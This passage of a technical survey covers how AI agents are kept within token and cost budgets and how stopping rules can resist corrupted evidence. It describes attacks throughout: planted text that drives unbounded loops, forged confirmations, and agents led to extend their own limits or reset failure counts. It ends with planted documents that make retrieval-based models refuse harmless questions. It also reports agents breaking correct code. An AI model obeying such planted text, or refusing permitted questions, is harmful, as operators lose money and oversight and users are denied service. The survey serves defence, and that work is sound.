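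To prevent this, the harness can reserve the most tokens a call could use before making it, then return any unused tokens to the budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this maximum from the length of the prompt and the longest reply allowed. If an agent has 10,000 tokens left, its prompt takes 6,000 and the reply could take 5,000, the call could use 11,000 tokens, so the harness blocks it, even though the reply would probably have been short.

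Khan warns that reservations can fail with reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the reply limit doesn't cover. An operator who uses these models also needs the provider's limit on reasoning, particularly to guard against decoy problems.

### Whether a limit covers the loop

A limit works only if it applies to every pass through the loop. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that checks an agent's source code for this without running it. They call a loop with no effective limit an infinite agentic loop.

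IAL-Scan first translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description of its loops, calls, stored data, exits and limits. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others. Many of these links don't appear in the code as ordinary function calls. For example, a developer may register a tool in one place for the framework to call later, or one agent may hand a task to another. IAL-Scan restores these links based on how each framework works.

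In the graph, a feedback path is a set of steps that can lead back to one another. IAL-Scan keeps the paths that a normal run can reach and that make costly calls or add to the stored history. For each one, it identifies what determines whether the loop continues, such as a counter, the model's output or a tool's reply. It then checks whether a fixed limit constrains the whole path. For instance, a turn limit on one agent doesn't cover an outer loop in which an evaluator keeps sending that agent back to work, because the count restarts with each attempt.

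Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects. It found 340 candidate loops, which a language model filtered down to 74 reports. Manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). Each of the six false reports involved a real limit that the analyser had missed.

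Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true share is higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures by checking what two other methods had reported. Two repeat runs of the filter also kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

### A loop that only the model can end

One confirmed failure was in the code that connects an agent in Bisheng, an open-source project, to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The code sends the conversation to the model and checks a field in the reply for the reason the model stopped writing. If the reason is a tool call, the loop continues. When the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation, then sends it back to the model.

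The loop ends only when the model returns a different reason for stopping. The "break" statement exits only an inner loop that goes through the model's tool requests, and the outer loop then calls the model again. It has no timeout or maximum number of calls, and each search makes the next call more expensive. If an attacker's text made another search seem worthwhile every time, nothing in this code would stop the agent.

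IAL-Scan can find this failure because it is visible in the structure of the code. Hou and colleagues exclude loops where the code looks sound but the agent repeats itself without making progress. Yu and colleagues, for example, made an agent keep checking a directory until it reached its 200-call limit. IAL-Scan would not flag an agent like that, because a limit did cover the loop.

Unlimited loops already cost users money without any attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending, dated 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Khan searched for failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand account of two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

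### One budget for the whole tree

Limits multiply when one loop runs inside another. Suppose an agent can start four sub-agents, the harness allows five attempts at each sub-agent's task, and each attempt can take ten turns. Together, these limits allow 200 turns (4 × 5 × 10). If each attempt can start four sub-agents of its own under the same limits, the second level can add another 4,000 turns.

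To prevent this, the operator can set one budget for the whole tree and count every turn, retry and sub-agent against it. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents never add up to more than its own, and they suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve. An agent with 100,000 tokens that reserves 10% could give four sub-agents 22,500 each. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts each use of a resource against the process responsible and every process above it, so an agent can't escape its limit by delegating.

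Sub-agents that share a balance can still overspend it if they check it at the same moment. If two agents both read a balance of $1 and then each spend $1, they have spent $2. In Khan's test of this error, agents overspent in all 30 runs when the program didn't lock the balance during each update, and in none of 30 when it did.

Refunds can also cause overspending. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first worker sends its payment too, but the confirmation gets lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and refunds the allowance. The second worker spends the refund, and then the first worker's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

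Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat the allowance as spent until there is reliable proof that the payment didn't happen. If no proof arrives, the allowance stays unusable. This is safer than refunding it after a timeout, because an attacker who controls a tool could withhold confirmations.

Retries need limits too. In Chen and colleagues' system, each part of a task receives its normal budget only once. If something interrupts the work, recovery has to draw on a separate pool that the whole task shares and that never refills. Otherwise, an attacker could get new budgets by causing failures.

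### What a limit leaves to the attacker

A budget limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can still make the agent spend the whole budget. Suppose checking an invoice normally costs 50 cents and the limit is $10 per invoice. A fraudster who sends 1,000 invoices and makes each check reach the limit raises the bill from $500 to $10,000. A daily budget for all invoices would cap the total, but the fraudster could then use it up and prevent the company from checking genuine invoices.

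Chen and colleagues' experiments show the benefits and drawbacks of limits. They tested agents running Qwen3.8-Flash on tasks such as handling airline bookings and retail orders. Without an attack, agents used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of the tasks, with or without the budget system.

The system worked best against oversized tool output. When a tool returned 512 KiB of repetitive text, the agent without the system used 913,000 tokens. With it, the agent stayed below 220,000 tokens at every size tested, and its success rate was at most six percentage points lower.

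The system did less well against misleading text that stayed in the conversation. At the highest level of this attack, it reduced token use from 275,000 to 213,000 by leaving more work unfinished. The agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without the system. Against repeated false timeouts, the system saved only 5% of tokens, because this attack had not increased token use much.

The recovery pool prevented much larger losses. Across the three kinds of attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the pool and 21% to 31% without it. An operator who sets a strict limit therefore needs to let the agent recover from an interruption, and to limit that recovery too.

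### How high to set the limit

Raising the limit lets more legitimate work finish, but it also lets an attacker use more resources. The largest amplification an attacker can cause is the limit divided by what a normal run uses.

Default limits vary widely. Tessl's *core agents*, a reference page for OpenAI's Agents SDK, gives a default of 10 turns. Narrative's *max iterations exceeded*, documentation for a commercial product, describes three rounds as sensible for trivial requests and 8 to 15 as often necessary for research tasks. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) describes a platform for long-running programs that allows 10,000 steps by default.

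The numbers aren't directly comparable because each product counts something different. They also tend to rise. An older version of LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* showed developers how to raise the limit to 100 steps. The same example now uses 1,000.

Long tasks need high limits. *Agent in a Bottle* allowed each run ten hours. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), agents looking for software vulnerabilities used an average of 3.9 million tokens per run across 200 ordinary runs. The tools that withheld their results in *Beyond Max Tokens* made models write at most about 90,000 tokens per question, so a single limit high enough for a company's longest tasks would barely restrict that attack on its short ones. The company therefore needs separate limits for different kinds of task.

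The simplest method is to set fixed limits. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests presets for a session. The strict preset allows 20,000 tokens, ten tool calls and $0.05, and the relaxed one allows 200,000 tokens, 30 calls and $0.50. An attacker can't influence these limits, but they may not suit the task.

Even a limit well above normal use can reduce success. Ye and Tan had agents write and revise code for 70 problems, with and without a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Agents with the limit also received updates on their remaining budget. Average use fell from 34,600 tokens to 3,500, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but a test of 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

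An operator can instead set the limit from the lengths of normal runs. Chen and colleagues record how many tokens the most demanding part of each training task needed and take a chosen percentile of those figures. They then test that number on held-out tasks and add a margin that covers all but a chosen share of them. Covering 95% requires at least 19 such tasks, and covering 99% requires at least 99. A task the agent failed to finish counts as needing unlimited tokens, so too many failures make it impossible to set a limit.

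Normal runs vary widely in length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a few coding problems used far more tokens than the rest. Even on the same problem, the most expensive runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. A limit that allows nearly all normal runs may therefore have to be several times the average.

Chen and colleagues fix their limits before deployment. If an operator kept recalculating them from live runs, an attacker could lengthen those runs and gradually raise the limits. *TokenCast* (2026) studies forecasts of an agent's token use made while it works, which could help operators adjust a budget during a run. But by then, the attacker's text may already have affected both the run and the forecast.

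The third method bases the limit on the value of the task. For the $100 invoice, the value-over-cost bound is 50 lookups. The table compares the methods for an agent that waits for a lead of eight, makes one lookup per turn and has an honest source. Such an agent needs 37 lookups on average.

| How the operator sets the limit | Lookups allowed | Honest searches cut short | Limit divided by average honest search |
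|---|---|---|---|
| A default of 10 turns | 10 | 95% | 0.3 |
| Value of full information | 50 | 22% | 1.4 |
| Long enough for 95% of honest searches | 88 | 5% | 2.4 |
| Long enough for 99% of honest searches | 128 | 1% | 3.5 |

The default is useless here because it ends almost every honest search. The value-based limit also ends many of them, since reaching a lead of eight often takes more lookups than a $100 decision justifies. Without a limit, the reactive attacker who corrupted 30% of lookups caused an average delay of 316 lookups. Any of these limits would sharply reduce that delay.

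For an invoice worth $10,000, the value-based limit would be 5,000 lookups, far more than an honest search needs. The limit based on normal runs stays at 88 or 128, because the invoice's value doesn't affect how many lookups it takes to reach a lead of eight. An operator can calculate both limits and use the lower one. If an honest search needs more lookups, a person or a program outside the model should decide whether to extend the limit, because planted text could lead the agent to extend its own.

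## Stopping rules that resist noise

A budget ends a search at the same point regardless of what the agent has found. A stopping rule can end it sooner, either because the agent has enough evidence or because more evidence isn't worth gathering. Under attack, the rule has to work even when some of the evidence is false.

### Capping the weight of one observation

In Wald's test, each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 for an ordinary lookup that points to "genuine". Suppose one lookup in ten returns something that looks decisive, such as a bank's statement about the account, and that such results are right 99% of the time, so each changes the odds by a factor of 99. A single forged denial would then cancel the evidence from eleven ordinary lookups and reopen a nearly settled case.

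The statistician Peter Huber proposed a remedy in 1965, which Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, explain and extend. Huber's test limits the ratio at both ends:

clipped ratio = max{c′, min{c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)}}

Here p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of observation x if the invoice is genuine and if it is false. The assumed corruption rate ε determines the two limits. The upper one solves

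(1 − ε) × {P₀[ratio < c″] + P₁[ratio ≥ c″]/c″} = 1,

and the lower one solves the same equation with the hypotheses exchanged.

The limit is the weight a decisive-looking result deserves once the tester allows for forgeries. At a corruption rate of 5%, a genuine invoice produces a decisive confirmation in at least 9.4% of lookups. A false invoice can produce one in up to 5.1% of lookups, 0.1% by mistake and 5% by forgery. A result that looked like 99 to 1 evidence therefore counts for only 1.85 to 1. At a corruption rate of 1%, it would count for 8.9 to 1. At 10%, it would count for 1.35 to 1, the same as an ordinary result.

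If every lookup is equally informative, clipping only makes the agent wait for a larger lead. When 10% of lookups are corrupted, clipping lowers the factor for each lookup from 1.5 to 1.17, which is the correct value if the corrupted lookups always favor the wrong answer. Clipping helps most when a few observations would otherwise outweigh all the rest.

Huber's test gives the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error, but Huber didn't explain how to set its thresholds for a chosen error rate. Saha and Ramdas solve this by dividing each clipped ratio by an upper limit on its average value under the hypothesis being tested. If that hypothesis is true, the running product of the results can't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the attacker sees all earlier observations before corrupting the next.

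The method requires ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the two honest distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For ordinary lookups on the invoice, it is 60% − 40% = 20%, so ε must be below 10%. This is the same limit as the earlier one for an attacker who sees each true result and changes only the correct ones.

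The test ends only when it rejects a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, at least 95% of runs never end. An agent therefore needs one test against "genuine", another against "false", and a budget in case neither test rejects its hypothesis.

### Intervals that hold whenever the agent stops

An agent that estimates a quantity, such as a supplier's average invoice, can stop when its confidence interval is clear enough to support a decision. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of records is fixed in advance. An agent that recalculates it after every record and stops once the interval is clear enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this because it is a series of intervals, one after each record, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value.

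Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, constructed one for corrupted data. After t records, the interval contains every candidate average m for which

|φ(λ(X₁ − m)) + … + φ(λ(Xₜ − m))| ≤ ln(2/α) + t × ln(1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε).

The X values are the records, α is the permitted error rate, σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of honest records, and λ is a scale the user chooses. The function φ is close to its input for small values but levels off at ±ln 2 (about ±0.69), so a false record can add at most 0.69 to the sum, however extreme it is. The term 1.5ε widens the interval to allow for corruption.

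The user must know σ and an upper limit on ε. For corruption rates up to one seventh, the interval's width eventually falls to 28σ√ε or less with high probability. For some honest distributions, no method can reliably get below σ√ε, however many records it reads.

The single $10,000 error that made the earlier agent read ten times as many invoices would barely affect a robust interval. But with a standard deviation of $100 and a corruption rate of 1%, σ√ε is $10, so an agent that waits for an interval narrower than $10 may never stop. With the value of λ that Wang and Ramdas recommend, the interval would level off at a width of about $64 even if no records were corrupted.

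The agent should therefore stop when every value in the interval leads to the same decision, however wide the interval is. If it only needs to know whether the average is above $1,000, an interval from $1,170 to $1,234 is enough. The agent should also stop if the interval is barely shrinking, since more records won't settle the question.

### Allowing for a fixed amount of corruption

In some cases an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of results. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study an agent that compares K options over T rounds, with results between zero and one and a total corruption of at most C. After n samples of an option, the interval extends on each side of its average by

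√(ln(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n,

where δ is the permitted error rate. The agent drops an option once its interval lies wholly below another's.

The second term is the most the corruption can move an average of n results. With C = 20, it is 0.2 after 100 samples and 0.02 after 1,000, so the attacker can delay the decision but can't prevent it. An option whose true average is Δ below the best one drops out after at most (36 ln(2KT/δ) + 6C)/Δ² samples.

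If the attacker instead corrupts a steady share of the results, C grows with n and the second term never shrinks. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the gap between the options to exceed the error that corruption can cause. The agent discards a share α of each option's highest and lowest results, averages the rest, and stops when the leader's interval no longer overlaps any other. It takes at least (2/α²) ln(1/δ) samples of each option, or about 600 if α is 10% and δ is 5%. The agent needs to know only an upper limit on the corruption rate, but the guarantee assumes the attacker doesn't react to what the agent does.

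An allowance slows the agent down even when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues' main method avoids this and doesn't require the agent to know C. It runs several copies of the elimination procedure at different speeds, and the agent picks one at random each round. A copy that it picks once in 64 rounds encounters only about one sixty-fourth of the corruption, so that copy is slow but reliable. When a slower copy drops an option, all the faster copies must drop it too. The agent gets a quick provisional choice and later corrections, which suits a choice it makes repeatedly, such as which supplier to use each week, better than a single payment it can't reverse.

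### How much corruption a conclusion survives

The corruption rate is usually unknown, so *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates from the data how many false results a conclusion could survive. Khosravi and Huo designed the method for leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, but it also applies to lookups that each support one of two answers.

It treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the invoice is genuine. Each lookup that supports "genuine" multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2, and each that supports "false" multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, where λ is a fixed bet between zero and two. If honest lookups don't favour "genuine" and nobody tampers with them, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the wealth is K, the number of false results that the conclusion survives is

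ln(αK)/c, rounded down,

where c is the most that one false result could have added to ln K. For a forged extra result, c is ln(1 + λ/2). If the attacker can alter an honest result after seeing it, c is about twice as large, at ln((2 + λ)/(2 − λ)), because the attacker can turn a loss into a win.

Suppose 120 of 200 lookups support "genuine", λ is 0.4 and α is 5%. The wealth is then $56, and the conclusion still holds if up to five results were forged or up to two were altered. After 1,000 lookups in the same proportions, it holds with up to 94 forged or 42 altered results. The agent can report that the invoice is genuine, along with how many forged or altered results it would take to overturn that conclusion.

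This also covers an attacker who uses all the false results at once. Clipping and robust confidence sequences do not, because they limit corruption at each step. To allow for a lookup the attacker fully controls, that limit would have to be at least 50%, and no test works at that level. In Khosravi and Huo's simulations, a burst of 20 forged results made a test with a per-step limit produce a false claim 27% of the time, and a burst of 40 or more always did. The rate for their own method stayed below 5%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of AI models, the rankings of clearly separated pairs withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes.

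The method limits false conclusions, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach a conclusion. An attacker who keeps adding results against the true answer can indefinitely hold down the number of forgeries the agent's conclusion can survive. Waiting until the conclusion can survive 50 forgeries only replaces one evidence threshold with another. The number is more useful in the agent's report, once the agent has stopped for some other reason.

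### Why noise calls for a lower threshold

Methods that hold the error rate fixed need more observations as corruption rises. When lookups cost money, buying those extra observations is often a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent waits for a lead of k and each lookup is correct with probability p. With r = p/(1 − p), the results for a random walk are

probability of a right decision: P = rᵏ/(1 + rᵏ)

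average number of lookups: k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1).

With $100 for a right decision and $1 a lookup, the agent's average gain over deciding at once is

100P − 50 − lookups = (2P − 1) × (50 − k/(2p − 1)).

With clean sources, p is 0.6 and the best lead is four. The agent is right 83.5% of the time after 13.4 lookups on average, and gains $20.10. If an attacker replaces 10% of lookups with results for the wrong answer, p is 0.54 and the best lead is two. The agent is then right 58% of the time after four lookups on average, and gains $3.97.

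| Lead the agent waits for | Gain with clean sources | Gain with 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $15.38 | $3.97 |
| 3 | $19.00 | $2.95 |
| 4 | $20.10 | $0.00 |
| 5 | $19.18 | −$4.76 |
| 8 | $9.25 | −$28.29 |
| 11 | −$4.89 | −$61.89 |

At a lead of four, the corrupted lookups cost exactly as much as the extra accuracy is worth. An agent that still requires its original confidence of 83.5% has to wait for a lead of 11, which takes 97 lookups on average and leaves it $62 worse off than if it had guessed. A fixed confidence level makes the agent buy more lookups as each one becomes less informative.

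The best lead falls as corruption rises, from three at a corruption rate of 5% to two at 10% and one at 13%. At 15%, a lookup is right 51% of the time and is worth exactly the $1 it costs. At any higher rate the agent should decide at once, even though lookups still provide some evidence until the rate reaches one sixth (about 16.7%).

The agent still gains at least $3.97 if an attacker with the same random 10% of lookups reacts to what it does. Pushing back against whichever answer is ahead, for example, would leave the agent with a gain of about $9. An agent with a low threshold is also harder to stall. An attacker who can choose which lookups to replace must replace about one in six to keep an agent from ever reaching a lead of eight, but every second one to keep it from reaching a lead of two.

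An agent that doesn't know whether its sources are clean could wait for a lead of three, which loses only about $1 compared with the best choice in either case. These figures assume that wrongly paying an invoice is as bad as wrongly holding one. If wrongly paying does more harm, the agent should require a larger lead to pay than to hold.

### When another lookup can't help

A language-model agent doesn't calculate gains like these, but developers can build simpler checks into its harness. The most useful one tests whether the remaining observations could change the action. If one option leads by five and the agent has five lookups left, the agent can stop immediately, because even five contrary results would only produce a tie.

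The check has to consider several lookups together. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) warns that several tests can be worth running together even when none is worth running alone. An invoice agent that considered one lookup at a time would therefore stop at a lead of one.

A check on the value of full information errs the other way, by stopping too late. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would be worth no more than its cost. With clean sources, the invoice agent doesn't reach that point until its lead is 12, when full information is worth 76 cents. The best lead, four, lies between the two checks' stopping points, so the checks can catch obvious mistakes but can't replace a well-chosen threshold.

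### Counting failures by purpose

An agent should also stop when its lookups keep failing. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses such a rule when training a search agent. The system scores how useful each search was and inserts an instruction to stop searching if the score stays below a threshold for a set number of searches in a row. An attacker who controls a source could probably defeat this rule by supplying one mildly useful result just before the count reaches its limit. A limit on total failures is harder to manipulate because a useful result doesn't reset the count.

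Telling an agent its budget doesn't make it notice that a source is failing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models with seven to eight billion parameters faced a source that kept failing. They typically answered at the eighth action when they knew they had eight, and at the sixteenth when they knew they had 16. The larger budget roughly doubled their calls to the failing source without increasing their success. An enforced stopping rule ended the search at the same action under both budgets. Adding a working backup tool did not make the agents base their decision to leave the failing source on the evidence.

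An agent should keep one count of failures for each purpose of a lookup, so that moving to a new source doesn't reset the count. The updating agent described earlier gives up on a silent source after 48 failures. It would tolerate 480 if it restarted the count for each of ten sources, but only 48 if it kept a single count of failed attempts to confirm the bank account.

The harness can require the agent to label each lookup with a purpose from a fixed list, such as "confirm the bank account" or "find the order". If the agent could invent labels, planted text could lead it to rename the same search and reset the failure count. A new source may be worth a few attempts, so a developer might allow four failures per source and twelve per purpose. Successes on other purposes shouldn't raise either limit, or an attacker could gain extra attempts by supplying useful results first.

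Software can recognise an error or a reply of "pending" as a failure. Deciding whether a long document helped is harder and may require a model, which the document could mislead. The harness therefore also needs a limit on the total number of lookups for each purpose, including those that seem to succeed. No published experiment appears to have tested counting lookups by purpose.

### Fixing the definition of done

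These checks work only if an attacker can't change what the agent is trying to establish. Before the agent opens any untrusted text, the harness can have it list the conditions for finishing, using only the user's request and company policy, and then lock the list. For the invoice, the conditions might be that a matching order exists, the amount agrees with it, and the bank account is the one on file.

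Anything the agent reads after the stopping conditions are set can provide evidence about them but can't add to them. If an attachment mentions a further check, the agent can record the suggestion, but only a person or a trusted policy can add the check to the list. Each condition also needs a definite end point, which the directory synchronisation in the OverServe attack lacked.

A locked list of conditions can leave out something important. If the supplier has changed banks, the account won't match and the agent will put a genuine invoice on hold. But it will have reached a decision that a person can review, whereas an agent allowed to add conditions might still be investigating.

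### Training a model to know when to stop

Developers can also try to improve a model's judgement of when it is done. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of nearly identical cases, one where stopping was right and one where it wasn't. Its main test used simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient. After each answer, a separate model attempted a diagnosis 50 times, which gave a success rate for stopping at that point.

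Liu and colleagues looked for conversations in which one answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "terminate". They then replaced the last question with a less useful one that brought the success rate below 30%, and labelled this version "continue". The two versions had the same length and differed only in the final exchange. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on about 4,800 examples, four-fifths of them labelled "continue".

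The model trained on paired examples chose better stopping points than the original model or one trained on randomly selected examples. The original rarely stopped, whatever it had learned in the conversation. The model trained on random examples stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, regardless of its content. The model trained on paired examples became much more likely to stop when it received the decisive answer. The method also helped, but less, on dermatology cases unlike those in the training data. On those cases, the other two models did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

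The written explanations had a less clear effect. On 102 conversations, half of them altered, the original model made the right choice 56.7% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but adding explanations brought it down to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without explanations had adapted too closely to this kind of conversation. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. It scored 77% on the model trained with explanations and 65% on the one trained without them, but the test used only about 30 conversations, too few to establish a difference of that size.

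### Stopping when repeated answers agree

A model can also answer the same question several times and submit the most common answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop collecting answers. The rule starts with a prior, learned from similar questions, for how a model's answers usually divide. After each new answer, it updates the probability that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often in the long run, and stops once that probability is high enough.

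With two possible answers, this amounts to waiting for a fixed lead, as in the invoice example. With more, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues prove that when the prior is known, counting only the top answer, the runner-up and everything else together is just as fast in the limit of small errors. The average number of answers needed is then about

ln(1/δ)/((p₁ − p₂) ln(p₁/p₂)),

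where δ is the permitted error rate and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers.

They tested the rule by drawing repeatedly from 40 saved answers per question. The table compares it with a standard rule that uses no prior, on a set of common-sense questions with a confidence target of 99%. Here, the prior came from other questions in the same set.

| Model | Answers needed without a prior | Answers needed with a prior | Accuracy without a prior | Accuracy with a prior |
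|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0 | 6.2 | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 12.0 | 9.1 | 90.0% | 89.3% |

The rule thus needed about a quarter to a third fewer answers, with little effect on accuracy. With a target of 95%, it always accepted the first answer from Qwen and GPT-4o mini, because the prior alone gave that answer a high enough probability of being the most common one.

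Neither team designed its method for attackers. CaRT's simulated patients answered honestly, and the trained model might mistake a planted claim that an essential record is still missing for one of its "continue" cases. The rule based on repeated answers could run much longer if planted text divides a model's answers almost evenly. At a 5% error rate, the formula requires about 11 answers when the top two have probabilities of 50% and 20%, but nearly 400 when they have 35% and 30%.

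### Misjudged confidence

Stopping rules based on confidence depend on that confidence being accurate. An overconfident agent stops too soon, as the invoice agent did when it ignored corruption.

Underconfidence causes delay. Suppose all the sources are clean, but a planted warning convinces the agent that 10% of its lookups are corrupt. If it insists on 83.5% confidence, it will wait for a lead of 11 and make 54 lookups instead of 13, leaving it $25 worse off than if it had ignored the warning. An agent that weighs gains against costs will lower its required lead to two and lose less than $5. Weighing costs therefore limits the harm from false alarms as well as from real corruption.

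Asking a model to state its confidence may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models predicted their own success poorly. Training their model to state a confidence score slightly improved simpler versions of CaRT, but not the full method.

A safer approach is to measure accuracy on cases with known answers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly check and repair their work. It tests on labelled examples whether its signal can separate the cases, then uses the result to choose between two stopping modes. A similar choice might have kept Morandi's debate rule from running to its limit. But labelled examples from clean sources can't show how accurate a source will be under attack.

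### Copied and correlated sources

Most of these rules also assume that each observation adds fresh information. Four web pages that copy the same directory give the invoice agent an apparent lead of four, but the pages amount to one lookup, so the agent is 60% sure and not 84%. If every pair of n equally reliable results has a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 lookups are worth about three independent ones, and no number of lookups is worth as many as four.

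Repeated answers from one model are especially prone to this. Huang and colleagues assume that the answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and their rule identifies the model's most common answer, whether or not it is true. If the same planted passage is in the context every time, the model's answers may quickly converge on the attacker's. Even without an attack, the most common answer was right on 87.6% of their common-sense questions, while one of the two most common answers was right on 93.3%.

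The agent should therefore group results by origin and count each origin once. It can trace a copied passage to its first publication, or group websites that have the same owner. An attacker who registers ten domains may still look like ten sources, so the agent should give more weight to records the company already trusts than to newly found pages.

Grouping can leave the agent with too few independent results to reach its threshold. If no independent source remains, the agent should stop with the evidence it has, because more copies won't change what it should do.

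## What the agent does when it runs out of time

An agent may use up its budget or run out of useful sources before it decides, but the invoice still needs an outcome. The agent's options then depend on what it has saved along the way and on its default action, which an attacker may know.

### An answer that is ready at any moment

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) contrasts such interruptible algorithms with contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and may return nothing meaningful if stopped sooner.

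A simple schedule makes any contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs it for one minute, then restarts it with two minutes, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the last finished result. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. For the eight-minute run, 15 minutes have passed by then, and the last finished result came from the four-minute run. The last finished run always had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, and no other schedule guarantees a larger share.

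Reasoning models come close to this behaviour without special training. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems and forced them to answer. Accuracy generally rose with how much reasoning the models had completed. But when stopped early, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long. A harness that stops the reasoning therefore also has to reserve tokens for the answer and limit its length.

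Telling a model to hurry was riskier on hard problems. Some models abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and it accounted for over 90% of the new errors after the instruction. Training can help models handle early cut-offs. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) varies the thinking budget at random during training and rewards the model for summarising its best solution so far. This improved answers at the full budget and at shorter ones.

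An agent can apply the same idea by keeping a short record outside the model and updating it after every lookup. The record should list the current best action, the evidence for it and what remains unknown. For the invoice, it might read: "Hold. The order and the amount match. Nobody has confirmed the new bank account." If the budget runs out, the harness can use this record without calling the model again.

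The record should keep the best result, which may not be the latest. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs and later tested each version. In the main experiments, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the code was correct. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken one. The agents couldn't see the official tests, so they couldn't be sure which version was best. A harness that saved each version with the results of the agent's own tests could at least return to the version that did best on them.

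### Five ways to end

With a record in hand, the agent can end an undecided run in several ways.

| Ending | Cost if it goes wrong | Can the company undo it? | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer so far: pay or reject the invoice | The full cost of a wrong decision | Often not, once the money has left | None |
| Partial result: report which checks passed | Small, unless someone takes it for a finished check | Yes | Someone finishes the checks |
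| Abstention: report that the agent can't tell | The cost of having no decision | Yes, until the payment is due | Someone starts again |
| Reversible step: hold the invoice until Friday | A short delay | Yes, until Friday | Someone confirms or cancels |
| Handover: send the record to a person | The reviewer's delay and mistakes | Yes, until the reviewer acts | The most |

Acting on the best answer so far suits decisions where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, such as choosing which of two reports to read first. For an irreversible payment, a short hold is usually better. A hold needs an end date and a rule for what happens then, because an invoice on indefinite hold is still undecided.

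Handing every doubtful case to a person works only while people have time to review them. If the agent includes its partial result, the reviewer can save some time by starting from the one check that failed.

### When the attacker wants the default

A default action ends the deliberation, but it also gives an attacker a new goal. If the invoice agent pays when undecided, a fraudster can get a false invoice paid just by creating enough doubt to last until time runs out. If it withholds the money, a rival can use the same doubt to delay an honest supplier's payment.

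Attackers can trigger one common default, a refusal to answer. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question in the collections that question-answering systems search. Each document made a harmless question appear to involve something the model shouldn't discuss, so the model refused under its own safety rules, even though the document contained no instructions. The attack worked across nine models, although the attacker had tuned the documents on a substitute system and never queried the target. After filtering for prompt injection, the attack's success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the best earlier attacks.

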